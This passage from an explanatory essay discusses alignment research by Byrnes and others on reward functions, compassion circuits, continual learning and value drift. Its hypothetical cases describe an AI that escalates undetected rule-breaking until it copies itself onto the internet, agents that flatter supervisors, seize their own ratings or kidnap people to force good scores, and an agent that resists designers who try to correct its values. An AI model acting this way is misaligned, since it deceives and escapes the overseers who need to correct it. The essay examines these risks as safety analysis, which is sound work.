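He compares this with an AI in training that sometimes breaks a rule without getting caught. At first the violations are small and easy to excuse. Each one helps the AI get something it wants and goes unpunished, so its value function gradually assigns more value to undetected rule-breaking. Eventually the AI might copy itself onto the internet and start gathering resources and power. Both he and the AI receive increasingly antisocial offers that seem to have no personal downside, but only the AI learns to accept them.

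Byrnes explains that his own choice does have a personal downside. When he thinks about the suffering aliens, his innate drives produce a displeasure as real and immediate as that of stubbing a toe. He calls the AI's reward function "behaviorist" because it depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world, so the AI loses nothing unless someone catches it. A non-behaviorist reward function also depends on what the agent is thinking.

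This does not explain how innate drives could respond to a thought about aliens that have no faces and communicate by gurgling, since humans never encountered such creatures as they evolved.

### A detector that learns only when people are present

Byrnes proposes an answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). A newborn's brain can't contain a ready-made link between compassion and the concept of a friend, because the concept doesn't exist yet. But brainstem circuits can respond to simple cues such as a face, a human voice, or the way people walk. These cues are crude and sometimes wrong. Each one switches on an innate signal that roughly means "I am thinking of another person".

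A learned detector then learns which patterns in the world model accompany this signal. After enough experience, it can trigger the signal by itself, for example in response to a letter from a friend or a memory of one. In Byrnes's account, the detector updates only when innate cues confirm that a person is there. At other times its learning rate is zero, but it still responds to patterns it has already learned.

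Without the pause in learning, a person would learn to disregard the interests of absent friends. Suppose the detector's output for the concept "friend" starts at 0 and its learning rate is 0.5. Three meetings with a friend, each confirmed by a face or voice, raise the output to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The friend then moves abroad. If every thought of the friend counted as a mistake because no face or voice confirmed it, three such thoughts would lower the output to about 0.11. With the learning rate at zero during those thoughts, the output stays at 0.875. A more sophisticated detector without the pause could learn to respond only to friends in the room, which would also lead the person to disregard the interests of absent friends.

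Compassion requires the brain to detect a person and also to register how that person feels. Byrnes suggests that when someone notices another person, Zoe, the innate signal briefly turns the observer's attention away from their own bodily feelings. During that fraction of a second, any feeling that the observer's world model represents is likely to be one they associate with Zoe. A second predictor, which has learned to recognize the observer's own pleasure and displeasure, now responds to Zoe's.

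If the brain has classed Zoe as a friend, her apparent pleasure produces positive reward and her apparent displeasure negative reward. If it has classed her as an enemy, the signs reverse, and the same circuit produces spite. The reaction is also stronger when dealing with her feels important. For example, an employee may like a neighbor and a boss equally but care more about how the boss seems to feel.

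Byrnes acknowledges in the paper's subtitle that the neuroscience is a sketch. He is very confident about the innate cues and the learned detectors, fairly confident about the role of attention and changing learning rates, and much less confident about the compassion circuit, which he describes as "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where in the brain the "thinking of another person" signal is, but his best guess is a small group of cells in the hypothalamus. He suggests looking for it by finding the brain's face detector and tracing its output. In the preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he still aims only to "sketch an answer".

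The evidence from animals is also inconclusive. Rats free other rats from a trap, but only those they are friendly with. This is consistent with a compassion circuit, but Byrnes points out that rats may simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

One critic objects that pausing the learning rate isn't selective enough. If a spider appears in a dark corner, the brain would also learn to fear the corner, the person standing nearby and the fabric the observer is wearing. In a comment on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes replies that attention moves about ten times a second and that the spider pulls it away from everything else, so fewer things are active at the moment of learning than the critic assumes. The reply is plausible, but an experiment would have to check the timing it depends on.

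### What the pause does and doesn't explain

The two human cases differ in where the learned error lies. Anna's value function does not match her reward function on the drug. In Byrnes's account of compassion, the learned detector helps produce the reward. His value function could predict perfectly that harming the aliens would feel bad. It would then match his reward function, and further value updates would not change his compassion. The mismatch is between the detector and the innate cues, which would never have identified a gurgling alien as a person.

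In 2025 Byrnes thought that pausing updates was at least part of what makes human social drives work. He partly withdrew this the following year in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, where he stands by what he wrote about Omega but says he had wrongly come to associate paused updates with kindness. The important part of the Omega case is that the reward function responds to the right thing, the belief that the aliens are happy. A pause by itself leads to excessive caution and phobias, such as a lasting fear of spiders.

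That correction seems right, because a pause preserves whatever the detector has learned. An agent that had learned to enjoy other people's suffering would keep that enjoyment too.

People can also avoid the reward that compassion depends on. Byrnes thinks that people constantly and half-consciously choose between empathizing with someone and shutting that person out, largely based on which feels better. Someone who kept accepting Omega's offers could avoid thinking about the aliens, much as Anna avoids the drug.

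A commenter on the 2025 post suspects that at least 1 to 5 percent of people would keep pressing the button. The commenter thinks people behave well mainly because they depend on one another and often get caught, and cites the colonization of Africa as a case where neither restraint applied. Byrnes agrees, and says he uses human kindness to show that such motivation is possible, not that it is common. One reliable example would be useful to an AI designer even if most people failed the test.

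But compassion alone would be an unsafe reward function, however well an agent preserved it. Byrnes expects that an AI rewarded only by people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, forcing on them the experience that Anna avoids. He thinks part of the reason people don't do this is a second drive, the wish for approval from those they respect. That wish can develop into pride in being honest and respecting what others want.

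He is unsure whether such pride would last in an agent far more powerful than anyone around it. People sometimes go wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power, which suggests that staying kind may require occasional contact with others who could catch and shame them. He tentatively thinks that some motives can survive a great imbalance of power, but that this doesn't happen automatically.

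### Too much updating or too little

Byrnes uses these cases to describe a dilemma about continual learning. Continued updating tends to correct goal misgeneralization, but if the reward function is flawed, it also leads the agent to exploit the flaws. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, an agent might kidnap people's families to force those people to give it good ratings.

In the following made-up case, an AI assistant gets its reward from a supervisor's ratings. The last column shows its values after a little training.

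| Plan | Value the designers intend | Actual reward | Agent's early value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the supervisor's problem | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Flatter the supervisor | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Seize control of the ratings | −100 | 100 | 0 |

At first the agent prefers flattery to solving problems, which is goal misgeneralization. If it tries both plans often enough, the value of solving problems approaches 10 and the value of flattery approaches 3, so it starts to prefer solving problems. But if it seizes control of the ratings even once, a learning rate of 0.5 raises the value of that plan from 0 to 50, and the agent will prefer to do it again.

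Until then, its error about the third plan protects the designers, just as Anna's error about the drug protects her work. An agent that liked solving problems might avoid seizing the ratings because it foresaw this change. But the designers can't rely on that, because the agent may never face a clear choice. Like the AI in the comparison with Omega, it could begin with a minor trick that slightly improves its ratings, and each success would make the next, larger trick more attractive.

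The designers could instead stop the updates after the first two values are right but before the agent tries the third plan. Byrnes thinks a single stopping time is too crude, partly because an agent may learn a nearby wrong goal before the intended one. In the table, stopping too soon would lock in flattery.

In the smoking and compassion examples, updating seems to stop more selectively. A person who avoids cigarettes keeps acquiring other tastes, and the proposed compassion detector stops updating only when no one is around. Stopping some updates still leaves the agent open to concept extrapolation, because its fixed values attach to concepts that change as it learns. It also makes the result depend on the order of the agent's experiences. With full updating, designers can at least study the reward function and ask which strategies it would favor, though they will miss some that nobody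 has invented yet. If updates stop partway, designers have less information for predicting what the agent will do.

One commenter points out that the terms "too much" and "too little" suggest a safe amount in between. An agent could have both problems at once. For example, the assistant in the table could learn to manipulate its ratings while still overvaluing flattery. Reducing one problem may worsen the other, but a middle setting wouldn't guarantee that either was small.

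Another commenter would rely less on the reward function and more on upbringing, with people talking to an AI and teaching it as they teach children, before it became superintelligent. Byrnes agrees that the training environment matters, but he thinks no environment could make up for the flaws of any reward function published so far. A continually learning agent also ends up in the real world, which its designers can't control. He compares the agent to a mouse that has learned that the smell of cheese comes before a meal. If that stops being true, the mouse generally unlearns the association, whatever happened when it was young.

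"Unlearns" may be too strong, since the animal experiments on extinction suggest that an old association can return when the setting changes. Byrnes also cites identical twins, whose personalities are about equally similar whether they grow up together or in different families in the same country. But personality is a broad trait, and twins with similar personalities could still want quite different things. Byrnes concedes that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela who had lived among the Yanomami, an Indigenous people of the Amazon, would probably have had quite different goals.

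By 2026 Byrnes leaned toward continued updating. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he describes repeatedly rejecting one approach because of one side of the dilemma, then rejecting its replacement because of the other. He now thinks that designers who have to choose should mostly let values keep changing, as people do, and trust the agent to use foresight to protect what matters most to it. He also suggests that the agent start by advising people, before new technology has changed the world beyond what its training covered. This postpones some of the problem, though he notes that hard thinking about philosophy could unsettle an agent's concepts even without new technology.

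For this to work, continued updating has to produce good values before the agent becomes able to protect the ones it has.

### Inserting a value and guarding it

Designers could also insert the right value directly, as in Byrnes's plan to give a concept such as "human flourishing" a very high valence. They would then need to keep later learning from undoing the edit. They could stop all updates to desires, but Byrnes considers it more realistic to change the learning algorithm so that the inserted desire can never fade and no other desire can become comparably strong.

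Designers would still let the agent have other desires, because its learned habits may depend on them. Byrnes expects that designers could keep those desires weak without making the agent much less capable.

However, limiting each desire might not be enough. Suppose "human flourishing" has a value of 100, nothing else can exceed 40, and the agent scores a plan by adding the values of everything in it. A plan that serves three other desires can score 120 and beat a plan that serves only human flourishing. The designers would have to limit the combined influence of the other desires, which is harder because the agent can keep forming new concepts.

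John Wentworth made a similar proposal in 2022 under the title "Just Retarget the Search". He expects an agent's beliefs and desires to be mixed in a single learned structure, whereas Byrnes expects two separate ones. If Wentworth is right, designers would first have to find the part of the network that holds the goal, and limiting later changes to it would probably be harder too.

An agent might help to guard a value that its designers had inserted. If it wanted people to flourish and understood its own learning, it would have the same reason as the disarmament campaigner to avoid experiences that would corrupt that value. But it would protect its own understanding of "human flourishing", including any mistake in it, and could resist designers who tried to correct the mistake.

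One commenter sees no general way to handle values in radically new situations except to freeze both the values and the concepts they depend on. That would keep the meaning of "human flourishing" fixed, but it would also prevent the agent from revising much of its world model. Byrnes rules this out because he thinks an agent must keep learning how the world works to do anything important.

Several commenters think Byrnes underestimates how well an AI could apply an inserted value. One argues that the language model Claude Opus already reasons sensibly about unfamiliar moral cases. Another guesses that Byrnes's own moral judgment after a day's reflection would be closer to the model's than to most people's. Byrnes replied that he might have been thinking about part of this problem wrongly, but he expects later systems to rely less than such models do on imitating human writing, or not at all.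 The commenters' evidence is therefore encouraging mainly for agents that acquire their moral concepts much as language models do.

### Memory and reflection after deployment

Language models raise a version of the same problem when developers give them memory. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that developers will do this because a worker who can't learn anything new is of little use in most knowledge work. By memory he means any learning during use that lasts beyond a single session. A model with memory will accumulate new beliefs and behaviors, and he thinks this could change its effective alignment.

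The argument also applies to a brain-like agent whose designers have frozen its value function, because the agent's concepts can still shift. An agent that values "helping my supervisor" might conclude after a year that its real supervisor is the company's largest shareholder, and start working against the person who gives it instructions.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* identifies three ways a language model's goals could change after deployment: developers may lose control over how the model generalizes from new experience, the model may reason about its objectives and revise them ("reflective goal-formation"), and goals may spread between copies of the model through shared memory. According to the post, developers now have a last-mover advantage, which continual learning would remove. In the two-stage mazes, the last stage strongly influenced what agents pursued,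 and with continual learning the last stage is whatever the agent is currently doing.

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, an overview from the same series, expects reflection to become more common. An agent with an open-ended task has to think about which subgoals to pursue, and if it has memory, it keeps its conclusions. It may then begin to reflect on its values as well. The series also warns that such an agent could do most of its learning on the job, from experiences that nobody chose with alignment in mind.

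Reflection could correct a misgeneralized goal or make it worse. An agent that valued both coins and walls might work out that only coins had ever brought reward, and stop going to walls. But its past rewards could also fit the conclusion that it had always wanted to reach the end of things, and it might decide on that instead and apply it everywhere.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, discusses the more general hypothesis that an aligned system will drift out of alignment after enough changes. One argument for it compares the system to a warm pot in a cold room. The heat is in an unusually specific arrangement, so random motion spreads it out. Alignment is similarly specific, so random changes to a system's weights or memory should tend to destroy it.

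The comparison to a pot losing heat is weaker for brain-like agents than for systems that don't monitor themselves, because an agent that foresees unwanted changes in its values can try to prevent them. But it may not start protecting its values until they have already drifted, in which case it will have the same reason to protect the new values as it would have had to protect the original ones. It can also miss changes that are small or that result from its own reasoning.
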